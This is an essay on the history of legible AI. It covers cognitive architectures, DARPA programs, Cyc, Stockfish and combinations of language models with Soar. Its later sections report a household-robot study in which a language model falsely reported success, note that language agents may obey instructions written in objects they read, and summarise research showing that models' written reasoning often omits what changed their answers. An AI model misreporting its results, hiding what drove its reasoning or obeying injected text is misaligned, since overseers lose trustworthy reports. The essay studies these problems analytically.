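Budget cuts are another possible explanation for BICA's end, though the figures don't fit it well. Congress cut $30 million from DARPA's 2007 request for "Integrated Cognitive Systems", according to CRA's *Compromise Reached on FY 07 Defense Approps; Cognitive Computing Suffers Cut* (2006). That account paid for a different program, the personal assistant described below, which survived. BICA's money came from another account, Foundational Learning Technology. The *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2007) lists $33.1 million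 for that account in 2007, the amount DARPA had requested a year earlier and $10.7 million more than in 2006. DARPA could have moved money between accounts, so the cut may still have played some part. But BICA's account was growing when the program ended, and DARPA was using it for other research on machine learning.

Some of the teams continued with other funding. The Navy funded O'Reilly's continued work with Carnegie Mellon researchers on vision and navigation. The same partnership joined ACT-R to Leabra in SAL. HRL Laboratories, another participant, went on to a DARPA program to build brainlike hardware, according to Nanowerk (2008). Mueller (2010), in *The Cognitive Decathlon*, reports that many of the decathlon's tasks had become available in free software for psychology experiments.

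### CALO and Siri

DARPA's Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL) program had the more practical aim of producing a software assistant for military commanders that could take advice in ordinary language and improve with experience. Its largest project was CALO, which the research institute SRI International led from 2003 to 2008. PAL cost $29 million a year in 2004, according to Nextgov's *DARPA tech chief envisions the future* (2004), and $39.2 million in 2007.

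CALO combined many programs that learned from a user's email, documents and meetings. SPARK, the program that managed tasks, was a BDI agent descended from PRS, so this part of CALO chose among readable plans. DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2008) reports that by the end of 2007 the assistant had learned a user's interests and priorities and used them to sort email, prepare briefings and find documents. It also reports that the assistant had worked on real data from a military command's website. DARPA made these claims in a request for more money, and gave no scores or comparison with ordinary office software.

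The most humanlike ability on DARPA's list for the assistant, examining its own behavior and learning from it, was still future work in both the 2007 and 2008 budget documents.

SRI formed a separate company, Siri, in 2007, and Apple bought it in 2010. Siri's original design used networks of concepts that people had written for each kind of task. If a user asked for a table for two near the station, one part of the network picked out the number of people, another picked out the place, and a part for restaurant bookings combined them. Siri asked for the time if it was missing, then sent the complete request to a booking service.

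A programmer could read such a network and see why Siri had asked about the time, but the network described restaurant bookings rather than how a mind works. Siri kept CALO's idea of an assistant that gets things done through other services, but dropped most of its long-term learning about the user and its planned self-examination. A separate statistical system handled speech recognition. Siri's popularity is therefore evidence that people wanted a talking assistant and that hand-written task descriptions were good enough to start with, but it is almost no evidence for or against humanlike architectures.

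### ICArUS and human bias

In December 2010 IARPA, which funds high-risk research for US intelligence agencies, started ICArUS, a program to build models of "sensemaking", the process by which people find patterns and causes in incomplete data. IARPA's *ICArUS* specifies that the models should be organized like the human brain and should reproduce human biases as well as good performance. According to MITRE's *ICArUS*, the program ran in two phases until June 2014, and a separate organization, MITRE, tested the models. The Register's *CIA's DARPA working on human-brain-mimicking tech* (2011) reports that one contractor, BBN, won a $3 million award.

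Here is an invented example of what the models had to do. An analyst thinks there is a 40% chance that group A carried out an attack. A new report arrives that is twice as likely if group A did it. The correct estimate is now:

```
(0.4 × 2) / (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1) = 0.57
```

People often stay too close to their first estimate, which psychologists call anchoring, so the analyst might say 48%. A program that advises analysts should output 57%, but a good ICArUS model should reproduce the analyst's 48%.

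Another bias is probability matching. If group A is behind 70% of attacks and group B behind the rest, an analyst who always guesses A will be right 70% of the time. People tend to guess A about 70% of the time instead, which makes them right only 58% of the time.

Lebiere and colleagues developed their model of intelligence analysts in this program and compared it with two groups of people on a series of six tasks. The model correctly predicted the presence and size of four biases: anchoring, probability matching, confirmation bias, and judging likelihood by resemblance. The researchers also tested it on data that had not been available when they first developed it. This is better evidence than a fit to known results, though psychologists had described all four biases long before.

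Lebiere and colleagues built their model in ACT-R, which came from psychology, so the result doesn't support IARPA's assumption that a model should follow the structure of the brain. A model of this kind could help intelligence agencies predict where analysts will go wrong. As the program ended, MITRE (2014) was still discussing what those agencies might take from it.

### Explanations and alignment in newer programs

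In 2017 DARPA started a program called Explainable Artificial Intelligence, which Gunning also managed at first. Eleven teams tried to develop ways to explain machine-learning systems to their users. DARPA was now adding explanations to systems that already performed well, instead of trying to improve the performance of systems that people could already understand.

DARPA's In the Moment program, announced in 2022, deals with decisions that have no agreed right answer, such as which of several badly wounded people a medic should treat first. Researchers measure attributes of human decision-makers, such as their willingness to take risks, and adjust software to match a particular person or group. The evaluators want to know whether experts would be more willing to hand decisions to software that shares their attributes.

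The program's automated decision-makers don't have to reason as the experts do. One team, at the software company Kitware, steered language models toward attributes such as fairness on 62 medical scenarios. Suppose a surgeon and a language model both treat the youngest patient first in every test. The surgeon may be trying to save the most years of life, while the model may have learned to favor children. They would disagree when an older patient's better chance of survival meant that treating that patient first would save more years. Matching attributes can therefore make a system's choices more acceptable without making them legible.

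DARPA's Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning program, also from 2022, is closer to the older hope of inspectable AI. Its teams are to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning and produce evidence that the combination will behave safely, with drone surveillance as a test case. The program aims to close the gap in the BDI proofs, which covered an agent's decisions but not its sensor input. A related program, Environment-driven Conceptual Learning, aims to teach AI to form its own symbols from language and images, in three phases over four years according to ExecutiveGov. If those symbols were both accurate and readable, they would help with the problem that Harnad's learned detectors left open.

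The Institute for Defense Analyses says it reviewed 15 older cognitive architectures, including Soar and ACT-R, and drafted a new design for DARPA as a starting point.

### Comparing the outcomes

| Program | Tests | Ending |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot's Associate | Demonstrations in simulators | Finished, but never entered service on a fighter |
| BICA | Designed but never run | Stopped after the design phase for "changing priorities" |
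| PAL | Yearly experiments and trials on military data | Passed some of its technology to military projects and to Siri |
| ICArUS | Comparisons with human data | Completed both phases |

The programs with narrower aims lasted longer. PAL had to be useful in an office, and ICArUS had to match people on a few set tasks, so both could show progress within a year or two. BICA had to model most of the mind before its main tests made sense. That is a reason to expect sponsors to lose patience with this kind of research, but it doesn't show that the research would have failed. PAL's survival isn't evidence for humanlike architectures either, because PAL combined so many methods that nobody could tell which ones made it work.

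Better tests might have been hard to find. *In Search of Insight* (Rosenbloom, 2025) reports that repeated workshops and papers on how to evaluate cognitive architectures rigorously have never truly succeeded. Rosenbloom accepts this as a drawback of studying whole minds, but without rigorous evaluation, a sponsor short of money has little besides its managers' judgment to rely on.

In February 2006, DARPA planned to give BICA's tests to both brain-inspired systems and traditional AI to see which did better. That comparison would have been the most useful one here, but DARPA's list of BICA's accomplishments a year later included the tests and not the comparison.

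## 2012 to 2022: why learned systems overtook production systems

DARPA planned to compare brain-inspired systems with traditional AI but never did. Even without that comparison, cognitive architectures had clearly fallen behind, because from 2012 on, neural networks trained on large amounts of data did so well at vision, games and language.

Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016), in *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, examined 84 architectures and more than 900 projects that used them. More than a third of the projects reproduced psychology experiments, and nearly a quarter involved robots. The table sets their findings beside some well-known results from learned systems:

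| Area | Cognitive architectures in the survey | Learned systems |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | Almost half had no vision. Robots usually searched for brightly colored or easily recognized objects, some with printed barcodes attached. | In 2012 AlexNet, allowed five guesses per photograph, missed the right label 15% of the time. The next-best contest entry missed it 26% of the time. |
| Games | Soar played tic-tac-toe, the eight puzzle and a few video games, usually as a step toward other problems. | In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, 4–1. |
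| Language | Robots generally expected commands in a set form with a limited vocabulary. | In 2020 GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write essays without separate training for each. |

The comparison is a little unfair, because many of the architectures were meant to explain people, not to win contests. Kotseruba and Tsotsos also left deep learning out of their survey, partly because each learned model did one job (AlphaGo, for example, couldn't label a photograph) and none offered a unified account of intelligence. But most of the architectures had a similar limit, because their builders demonstrated each new skill with a separate model, knowledge base or set of parameters. An architecture called SPA was a rare exception that could do eight unrelated tasks without such changes. The objection that learned models did only one job no longer held after GPT-3 and its successors. By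 late 2026 a single learned model can converse, interpret pictures and write software.

Why cognitive architectures fell behind matters to anyone who wants legible AI. More money might help if they lost because few people worked on them, but it won't if nobody can write down enough knowledge by hand.

### Cyc and the limits of writing by hand

Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984, was the largest attempt to write knowledge by hand. It is a huge, readable system that stores common sense as statements in logic. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) gives as examples that an apple falls if you let go of it and that a person can't throw one into space. Cyc isn't a cognitive architecture, because it doesn't try to copy the memories and processes of the human mind.

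According to the essay summary quoted in mjtsai's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), Lenat predicted that once people had written enough knowledge into Cyc, it would start learning for itself by reading texts and running its own scientific experiments.

In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years of work, and probably twice that. According to Liu's *Cyc*, the project had 30 million rules after 40 years, which had taken 2,000 person-years and $200 million. If people wrote all of the rules, each person wrote about 60 per working day, at about $7 per rule.

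These figures count against the simplest explanation of the gap, that writing knowledge by hand is too slow. Cyc took about as much work as Lenat had thought likely and ended up with about 60 times as many rules. The two counts may define a rule differently, but the writing clearly didn't fall far behind the plan. Cyc's failure was that it never became able to take over its own education. Nobody knew how many statements that would require, or had a quick test for which ones were missing.

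Liu concludes that there is still no evidence that Cyc has general intelligence, and says the secrecy of Lenat's company, Cycorp, made matters worse. That secrecy also slightly weakens the conclusion, because outsiders had few chances to test Cyc. But a company with a system that could educate itself would have had good reason to demonstrate it. When Cyc went on sale through the company Lucid in 2016, the stated reason was its "doneness", although it still could not learn as Lenat had predicted.

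Cyc did better on legibility. Lenat and Marcus (2023) point out in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* that Cyc can show every step of an argument and document the source of each piece of knowledge. It has good step legibility even though it has nearly 5,000 times as many rules as XCON had.

To keep so many statements from interfering with each other, Cyc puts each one into one or more explicit contexts. Lenat (1995) compares these contexts to the plates in a suit of armor, which are small and solid and meet at only a few joints. In an invented example, "vampires exist" could be true in the context of a novel without affecting what Cyc concludes about a hospital. Cherniak allowed that this kind of compartment might make a mind-sized program manageable.

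Lenat avoided numerical probabilities because they would be more precise than anyone's knowledge. It is very likely that you can see a person's nose but not their heart, but nobody knows exactly how likely. If a programmer writes 0.99982 anyway, the last digits soon serve only to make one rule slightly outrank another. The same reasoning applies to Soar's learned values.

These precautions are sensible, but they don't show that anyone could predict how Cyc as a whole would behave. Lenat and Marcus themselves argued that a trustworthy general AI would have to combine Cyc's approach with language models. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) write in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* that building a comprehensive store of knowledge like Cyc is still a goal.

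### Stockfish replaces its judgment and keeps its search

Chess provides something closer to a controlled comparison, because Stockfish's developers changed how the program evaluates positions and left most of the rest alone.

Stockfish chooses a move by searching through possible moves and replies, then scoring the positions it reaches. Until 2020 it calculated the score from chess concepts that experts had written into the program. In a simplified, invented example, a position might get 1.0 for an extra pawn, 0.3 for having both bishops and −0.5 for an exposed king, for a total of 0.8. Anyone who thinks the total is too high can see which term they disagree with.

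In August 2020 the developers added a neural network that computes the score from basic facts about the position. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, they trained it on scores from moderate-depth searches of millions of positions. The same search could use either the network or the hand-written evaluation, so the developers could play the two against each other.

They measured the difference in Elo, the rating system used for chess players. A player rated 90 Elo points higher than an opponent is expected to score about 63% of the available game points, and one rated 250 higher about 81%.

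| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Network against hand-written evaluation, 60,000 fast games, 2020 | Network ahead by 93 Elo |
| The same with more time and eight processor threads, 40,000 games, 2020 | Network ahead by 89 Elo |
| Hand-written evaluation against the network of 2023 | Hand-written evaluation behind by about 250 Elo |
| Removing the hand-written evaluation from the combined program, three tests of 100,000 games, 2023 | Loss of about 2 Elo |

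The last two rows measure different things. The hand-written evaluation was much weaker by itself, but by 2023 the combined program hardly used it, so removing it made almost no difference.

Stockfish had at first used both evaluations. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, a version from August 2020 used the network only when the sides had roughly equal material and the faster hand-written evaluation otherwise, which gained another 20 Elo. The developers also hoped that the old code would suggest new inputs for the network or improvements to the search, but Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation* reports that this did not happen. They therefore deleted the code, about a quarter of the program, although they thought it was probably the best evaluation of its kind.

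The 250 Elo gap exaggerates the advantage of learning, because the developers had stopped improving the hand-written evaluation in 2020. The gap of about 90 is fairer, and it is striking because the hand-written evaluation was the product of years of expert work, while the network was one of the first anyone had tried in Stockfish. Even with the hand-written evaluation, Stockfish was already far stronger than any human player.

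People also still design much of the program. The explicit search remains, and on the fastest hardware Stockfish 18 can examine more than 500 million positions a second. In 2026 Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 Elo over version 18, and its developers credit part of the network's improvement to new inputs, chosen by people, that describe pairs of pawns.

In the forum discussion *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, syzygy and amchess (2023) disagreed about whether the chess program's old evaluation was humanlike. According to syzygy, it had always produced typical computer play. But amchess answered that its terms corresponded to factors that human players use, such as those described by Wilhelm Steinitz, a 19th-century world champion. Both could be right, because a program can use terms that people understand and still combine them with so much search that it doesn't play like a person.

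### Was the problem perception?

Perception was a weakness of cognitive architectures. Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that symbolic ones mostly took only prepared data as input. Robots that had to grasp objects were sometimes given plush toys, which are easier to grip. They found it surprising that so few architectures had adopted deep learning for vision, given how well it worked.

But perception can't explain the result in chess. Stockfish's hand-written evaluation had the exact position of every piece and still lost to a learned one. Language models also work with text, which is already made of symbols. If a lack of perception had been the whole problem, rules should have remained competitive in both areas, and engineers could have solved the remaining cases by attaching a learned detector to Soar.

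Judging a chess position is arguably a kind of perception too. A master sees at once that a king is in danger, much as anyone sees that an animal is a horse, and may be unable to say how. This makes the problem worse for readable AI, because it means that much of what people call judgment is hard to write down even when the inputs are clear.

### Learning that gained little from more data

Learned systems probably overtook production systems because most cognitive architectures could not turn large amounts of data into new abilities. Of the 84 architectures Kotseruba and Tsotsos surveyed, 19 didn't learn at all. Many of the others used explanation-based learning, the family of methods that includes Soar's chunking. Kotseruba and Tsotsos note that these methods help a program solve similar problems more efficiently but don't extend the range of problems it can solve.

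Nearly half of the architectures used reinforcement learning, which gets new information from experience. But once the three-number Eaters agent has ranked its three kinds of square correctly, it can't learn anything more from another million games.

Stockfish's networks had much more room to improve than its hand-written evaluation. The first networks learned from millions of positions, and by version 19 the developers were using hundreds of billions, scored by another strong chess network. They also changed the networks' design and training methods, so nobody can credit the gains to data alone. Still, the hand-written evaluation could not make comparable use of the extra positions, because a programmer could adjust its numbers to fit them but had to think of any new concept first.

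This explanation suggests that a readable system needs a way to acquire concepts its builders haven't thought of, and those concepts may not have names. It doesn't prove that readable systems must learn badly. CHREST, for example, learned patterns from chess positions, though only well enough to remember the positions.

### Matching costs and missing benchmarks

Slow rule matching is a weak explanation for why learned systems overtook production systems. Some Soar programs did slow down when they learned rules that took a long time to match, but Doorenbos had shown by 1995 that a program could match more than 100,000 rules efficiently. Lenat and Marcus say that Cyc can reason in real time with a very expressive logic once considered too slow. Neural networks also need enormous amounts of computing. In Stockfish, the network took longer to score a position than the hand-written code did, but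 the program played better with it because the scores were good enough to make up for searching fewer positions.

The size and habits of the field deserve more weight. Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that:

- Researchers spent about 15 years on an average architecture, which made major changes harder as time went on.
- Only about a third of the projects made their code available.
- Different architectures rarely reproduced the same psychology experiment. The Tower of Hanoi was the only task that a handful had in common, and even then they used different human data.
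- Papers had called for better testing since the early 1990s, and the problem remained largely unsolved.

AlexNet won a contest in which every entry labeled the same photographs, so other researchers could see immediately that they should change their methods. Without a shared test, people working on one cognitive architecture might not notice a better idea in another.

But shared tests don't necessarily favor readable systems. Computer chess has had clear measures of success for decades, and Stockfish's developers deleted their readable evaluation because of the results. Funding doesn't fully explain the outcome either, since Cyc had far more money than most academic projects. Better benchmarks would probably have helped researchers improve cognitive architectures, but researchers might also have seen sooner that learned systems were ahead.

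### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known general explanation. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that methods which make use of more and more computation eventually beat methods which build in human knowledge. The argument has four steps:

1. Researchers often try to build their knowledge into a program.
2. This helps at first, and they find it satisfying.
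3. Progress then levels off, and the built-in knowledge gets in the way of further improvement.
4. A breakthrough comes from the opposite approach, which uses search and learning to take advantage of cheaper computing.

Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. In a speech recognition competition that DARPA sponsored in the 1970s, some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, but statistical methods that relied on more computation won. Researchers kept trying to make programs work the way they thought their own minds worked, which Sutton calls a colossal waste of their time.

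Sutton doesn't mention cognitive architectures, but his criticism applies directly to them. Soar is an awkward case because its builders relied on search and learning, the general methods Sutton recommends. More computing helped Soar finish sooner, but chunking couldn't use it to produce new knowledge. A general method isn't enough by itself, so Sutton's lesson needs the added condition that the learning method keeps improving with experience.

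Chess also fits the lesson less neatly than Sutton suggests. Human knowledge and massive search worked well together from Deep Blue's victory in 1997 until 2020. Sutton acknowledges that the two don't have to conflict, but says that in practice time spent on one takes time away from the other.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied a week later in *A Better Lesson*, which argues that learning moves human work elsewhere without removing it. People design image-recognition networks to treat an object the same wherever it appears in the picture, and they collect and label the training examples. Brooks thinks some more knowledge should be built in, citing a network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person wouldn't make that mistake, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white.

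Brooks also objects to the resources that learned systems need. A child may need only a few examples where a network needs millions. The computers in a self-driving car use about 2,500 watts, while a human brain uses 20. Computing also might not keep getting cheaper as quickly. Brooks concludes that researchers should compare the total resources each approach requires, including human ingenuity.

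Brooks is right that people still do much of the work, and Stockfish's pawn inputs are a recent example. His warning about cost has held up less well as a forecast, because companies kept paying for larger networks and the networks kept improving. But where the human work goes matters for legibility, because a programmer who designs a network or labels a million photographs leaves behind much less to explain a particular decision than one who writes a rule. Even if the two approaches took equal ingenuity, the learned system would be harder for people to read.

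A commenter on Brooks's post suggested a middle course of building in knowledge that rules out wrong answers but not right ones, and added that it isn't at all obvious how to do this.

### Is complexity in the world or in the network?

Sutton also claims that the contents of minds are endlessly complex because the world is. If so, any system that knows enough about the world will be hard to read, no matter how people build it. In 2023, members of an online AI safety forum debated a version of this claim.

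One participant said that capable AI had to consist of huge networks of simple units, and that talking about much more interpretable alternatives distracts people with "fake options". The participant asked whether any other kind of model would be simpler if it were trained on all human text until it predicted text as well as GPT-4.

A critic answered that this undermines any hope of interpreting neural networks. If researchers can translate a network into a readable program, a readable program with the same abilities exists, and people could in principle write it directly. The critic compared training to programming blind and argued that someone who understood the problem should need fewer steps.

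The reply was that a program can exist without anyone being able to find it. Any network built from a common kind of simple unit can be converted into a decision tree that gives exactly the same outputs, but a method that searched for such a tree from the start might not succeed before "the continents collide". This is a strong point against methods that learn decision trees, but another participant noted that it doesn't cover every readable design. The participant's counterexample was chess, where people had written evaluations by hand that worked reasonably well, and they would have kept refining them if neural networks hadn't come along.

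Stockfish supports part of this. Its readable evaluation worked very well, and nobody can say how good it would be after another 20 years. But its developers could quickly find out whether each small change helped by testing it in thousands of games. Lenat's team had no such test for common sense, and 40 years of adding statements didn't bring Cyc to the point Lenat had predicted. More time seems to help mainly when people can measure their progress.

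An interpretability researcher agreed that systems designed to be readable from the start looked doomed, but disagreed that neural networks are hard to understand only because the world is complicated. Some of the difficulty comes from how the networks represent it. In superposition, for example, a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A different design might represent the same world less confusingly.

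Others wanted to keep the networks but connect them through narrow, deliberately designed channels. One participant endorsed Conjecture's Cognitive Emulation for this reason, while others suggested separating a system's model of the world from its goals, or giving it an explicit map that people could inspect. The participant who had spoken of fake options supported these efforts but expected limits on how far anyone could divide a capable system. Nobody in the discussion produced a system that settled the question.

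In a related exchange in 2025, one participant accepted that learned systems work better but denied that this made them inevitable. If readable systems are safer, people could agree to use them even though they perform worse. In chess this would be a small sacrifice, since the readable version of Stockfish can still beat any human. For common sense and language, people would first have to build a readable system good enough to choose.

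## 2023 to 2026: language models and cognitive architectures combined

Large language models learned from text much of the common sense that Cyc's builders tried to write down by hand. Since 2023, researchers have combined these models with cognitive architectures, hoping to use the models' knowledge while keeping decisions readable.

They have used three main designs. Suppose a household robot finds a mug on the counter and has never put one away:

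| | Model supplies knowledge | Model writes the rules | Model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the task | People write Soar's rules | The model writes Soar's rules and revises them after test runs | People write a loop, some memories and a list of possible actions |
| When the robot sees the mug | Soar has no rule for mugs, so it sends the model a question and checks the answer | A rule matches | The program puts the goal, the scene and some memories into a prompt |
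| What picks the next action | Soar's rules | Soar's rules | The model |
| What remains afterwards | A new rule | The same rules | A written record of what happened |

### A language model as Soar's adviser

Kirk, Wray and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis*, started with a robot agent that normally learns tasks from a person's instructions. Their version, STARS, gets its goals from a language model instead. For each object:

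1. The agent asks the model for a goal and collects many possible answers.
2. It simulates using each one, checking that it can parse the sentence, see every object mentioned and carry out the action.
3. If a check fails, it sends the model a correction, such as "No. Cannot see a cabinet."
4. The model picks the most reasonable of the remaining answers, which a person can approve or reject.
5. The agent plans how to reach the goal and learns from the plan, so next time it needs neither the plan nor the model.

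The baseline agent took the model's most probable answer without checking it. Both agents worked in simulation:

| Task | Objects | Goals reached, baseline | Goals reached, STARS | Words a person had to supply to reach 100%, baseline and STARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy a kitchen | 35 | 52.5% | 77.5% | 403 and 127 |
| Store groceries | 15 | 66.7% | 94.4% | 92 and 44 |
| Organize an office | 12 | 35.7% | 92.9% | 184 and 60 |

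Most of the improvement came from the checks. Collecting more answers without checking them didn't improve the results on any task. More than 70% of the model's answers about the kitchen were unusable. Many of the remaining kitchen mistakes came from missing context. When the researchers told the model to assume that dishes on the table were dirty, the kitchen score rose to 92.5%.

Kirk and colleagues used GPT-3 and GPT-4, so the failure rates they found are weak evidence of how often current models fail. But even a much better model can't learn from its training where a particular family keeps its cereal, so some checking will still be necessary. Lindes and Skiker (2025) propose a similar kitchen robot in *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World*. Soar would coordinate everything, and the language model would also translate people's ordinary speech into simpler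 forms that Soar can process. So far they have run only small experiments on the language part.

In this design, a person can see which goal the agent accepted, which checks the goal passed and which rules then fired. The trace doesn't show why the model suggested the cupboard, so the agent, like MYCIN, has knowledge without the reasons behind it.

*CogRec* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the design to recommendations. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, first wrote about 500 rules for Soar. Whenever Soar reaches an impasse, the system sends the model the user's profile, the candidate items and the reason for the impasse, then turns the reply into a new rule. On a set of a million film ratings, the right film was among CogRec's top ten suggestions 31.2% of the time, compared with 29.0% for the language model alone and 5.1% for Soar with about 20 hand-written rules. Soar's low score mostly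 shows that 20 rules aren't enough to recommend films, so the comparison that matters is with the language model alone, and that gain is small.

Hu and colleagues support their claim that CogRec is explainable with a worked example, not a test on users. The model recommends *Blade Runner 2049* because the user likes cyberpunk and the film is cyberpunk. The system turns these reasons into a rule. In simplified form, the rule proposes any candidate in any genre the user likes. If two candidates qualify, the rule proposes both, which leaves Soar with a tie again.

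A more general problem is how CogRec gets the rule's conditions. Chunking normally derives them by tracing a result back through the rules that produced it, but CogRec takes them from the language model's stated reasons. If the model actually chose the film because it is famous, the rule records the wrong reason. The rule does accurately explain later recommendations, because it produces them.

### A language model as Soar's programmer

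Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *NL2GenSym*, had language models write Soar rules for water jug puzzles, such as measuring 1 liter with a 3-liter jug and a 5-liter jug. One model writes the rules from a description in English, and Soar runs them. A second model, the critic, reads the results and suggests changes, and the cycle repeats. They tested 100 puzzles and counted a run as a failure after 500,000 decisions:

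| Source of the rules | Puzzles solved | Average decisions when solved |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 27,019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro or Qwen-Max, no example | 0% | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one example | 55% | 20,344 |
| Qwen-Max, one example | 66% | 20,670 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with test runs and critic | 86% | 14 |
| Qwen-Max, with test runs and critic | 91% | 16 |

The shortest possible solutions average 8 decisions. Removing the critic cut the success rate by 23 percentage points.

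However, the hand-written rules are a weak human baseline. Yuan and colleagues describe them as basic and not optimized. On the hard puzzles they needed an average of about 148,000 decisions, although none of these puzzles has more than 128 combinations of water levels. An ordinary search program could check every combination almost instantly. The experiment therefore shows that models can write working Soar rules, but not that they write better ones than a competent programmer.

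The models' rules are also narrower. The hand-written rule for filling a jug works for any size, but one generated program has separate rules for a 7-liter jug and a 9-liter jug. The critic predicted that this program would have "significantly more than 28" rules for a single puzzle.

Another generated program, which measures 2 liters with a 4-liter jug and a 9-liter jug, contains a rule named "reject empty when full" that actually applies when a jug is empty. The rule is apparently meant to stop the program from emptying a jug that is already empty. But its conditions don't require the empty jug to be the one the program would empty, so it also rejects emptying the 9-liter jug whenever the 4-liter jug is empty.

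This puzzle can be solved despite the mistake. One solution is to repeatedly fill the small jug and pour it into the large one, emptying the large jug only once, when the small one holds 3 liters. A test run on this puzzle can therefore succeed without revealing the mistake, which could block a solution to another problem. A careful reader can find the mistake in a program this short. Models may soon make it very easy to write 6,200 rules, as many as XCON had, but somebody would still have to find the interactions among them.

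### A language model inside a borrowed loop

In the third design, the language model makes the decisions. A language agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model to choose actions. Theodore Sumers and colleagues proposed a common design for these agents in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023). In their design, an agent has a working memory and long-term memories for facts, past events and skills. On each cycle it proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) argues that many successful language agents already follow designs from cognitive science and older AI.

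Sumers and colleagues compare a language model to a production system. A production rule can replace one string of text with another, and a language model assigns probabilities to many possible continuations. Nobody can print a list of the language model's rules, which makes it less legible than a production system.

*Applying Cognitive Design Patterns to General LLM Agents* (Wray, Kirk and Laird, 2025) examines ReAct, an influential method in which a model alternates between writing out its reasoning and acting. Wray and colleagues point out that ReAct, unlike a BDI agent, has no separate step for committing to a plan. If a ReAct agent writes that it will search the drawer and then walks to the fridge, the surrounding program has no record that the agent dropped an intention. They suggest testing whether a commitment step would improve ReAct's results.

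They also note that language models mix content with control, while most cognitive architectures keep the flow of control fixed. If a robot running Soar reads a label that says "throw this jar away", the words have no effect unless a rule tests for them. In a language agent, the words go into the same prompt as the user's instructions, and the model may follow them.

*From Language to Action* (Shaji, Huppertz et al., 2026) tested this design on a simulated household robot that had to put three objects on shelves or swap two objects. The language model could look around, move, grab and place things, and keep notes. After each task, it reported whether it had succeeded, and the program saved the report for future tasks. The robot completed some tasks and used its memories to plan, but the model sometimes reported success when it had failed. These false reports are readable, but they would mislead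 a person who checked the record and the robot when it next searched its memory.

### What language agents have taken from Soar and ACT-R

The July 2026 review *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* compares ten older architectures with dozens of recent systems, mechanism by mechanism:

| Older mechanism | What some language agents have | What none of the reviewed agents has |
|---|---|---|
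| ACT-R's activation and rule values | Learned policies for what to store, recall and discard | One calculation that links how accessible a memory is, how long recall takes and how useful it will be for the next action |
| Soar's impasses | Different responses to different tool errors, and the ability to undo steps or try them on a separate branch | A specific kind of impasse that opens a protected subproblem and returns a definite kind of result |
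| Soar's chunking | Lessons from past failures, and working code saved for reuse | A rule built from that result, with only the conditions that made it valid |
| BDI commitment | Explicit beliefs, goals and plans in a few systems | A general way to decide when to keep, suspend, hand over or abandon an intention |

The review's ratings of how fully each mechanism has carried over are provisional and come from one person. The review also doesn't claim that adding the missing parts would improve performance. A newer system, GraSP, had already filled one expected gap. It chooses among stored skills, checks conditions before and after each step, makes limited repairs, and falls back on a language model if the repairs fail.

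The lack of an equivalent to Soar's chunking matters for legibility. Reflexion, a language agent that writes itself advice after a failed attempt, might record "check the drawer first". The advice doesn't specify which rooms or objects it applies to, so the model has to decide each time. A Soar rule has explicit conditions, though they may be wrong. Wray and colleagues add that Reflexion's advice helps with further attempts at the same task but hardly transfers to other tasks. They also expect Soar's utility problem to return as agents store more of what they learn, because searching a large memory takes time.

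### Beliefs and plans in plain English

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini made the best-known case that language agents are legible in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A language agent stores its goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences.
2. The program around the model gives these sentences their roles, for example by including the current plan in the prompt that produces the next action.
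3. The agent therefore behaves much as a person with those beliefs and goals would.
4. People can read the sentences, so they can explain and predict the agent's behavior and correct its goals.

The second step is the argument's main strength, because a stored plan is one of the inputs to the next decision, while an explanation written after a decision may have had no part in it. The third step is weaker, because the model's training also affects what it does, and the agent's memory does not show that influence.

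The stored sentences can also be unreliable. In Generative Agents, a simulated village of language agents, an agent might record that Klaus worked in the lab all day and infer that he is passionate about research, which is a guess by the language model. The inference's effect on behavior is also uncertain because, as the July 2026 review points out, the meaning of stored text often depends on a later call to the model. Given the same sentence, one model might have the agent invite Klaus to a lecture, while its replacement might have the agent leave him alone to work. An ACT-R rule handles a matching fact the same way until somebody changes the rule.

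Researchers could test the argument the way Debrief tested its explanations of TacAir-Soar's decisions, by changing one stored belief or plan and rerunning the agent. If somebody changes "café" to "library" in a plan to visit the café and the agent still goes to the café, the plan isn't controlling the agent. The argument would support safety only if people could also use the memory to predict what the agent will do in situations its builders haven't tried.

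### Whether written reasoning reflects what produced the answer

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Written reasoning is called faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what changed their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored option A. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Stronger models have since replaced both, so the percentages are out of date. But the experiment shows that clear, sensible reasoning can leave out what changed the answer. This is a serious problem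 for anyone who wants to inspect a system by reading its reasoning.

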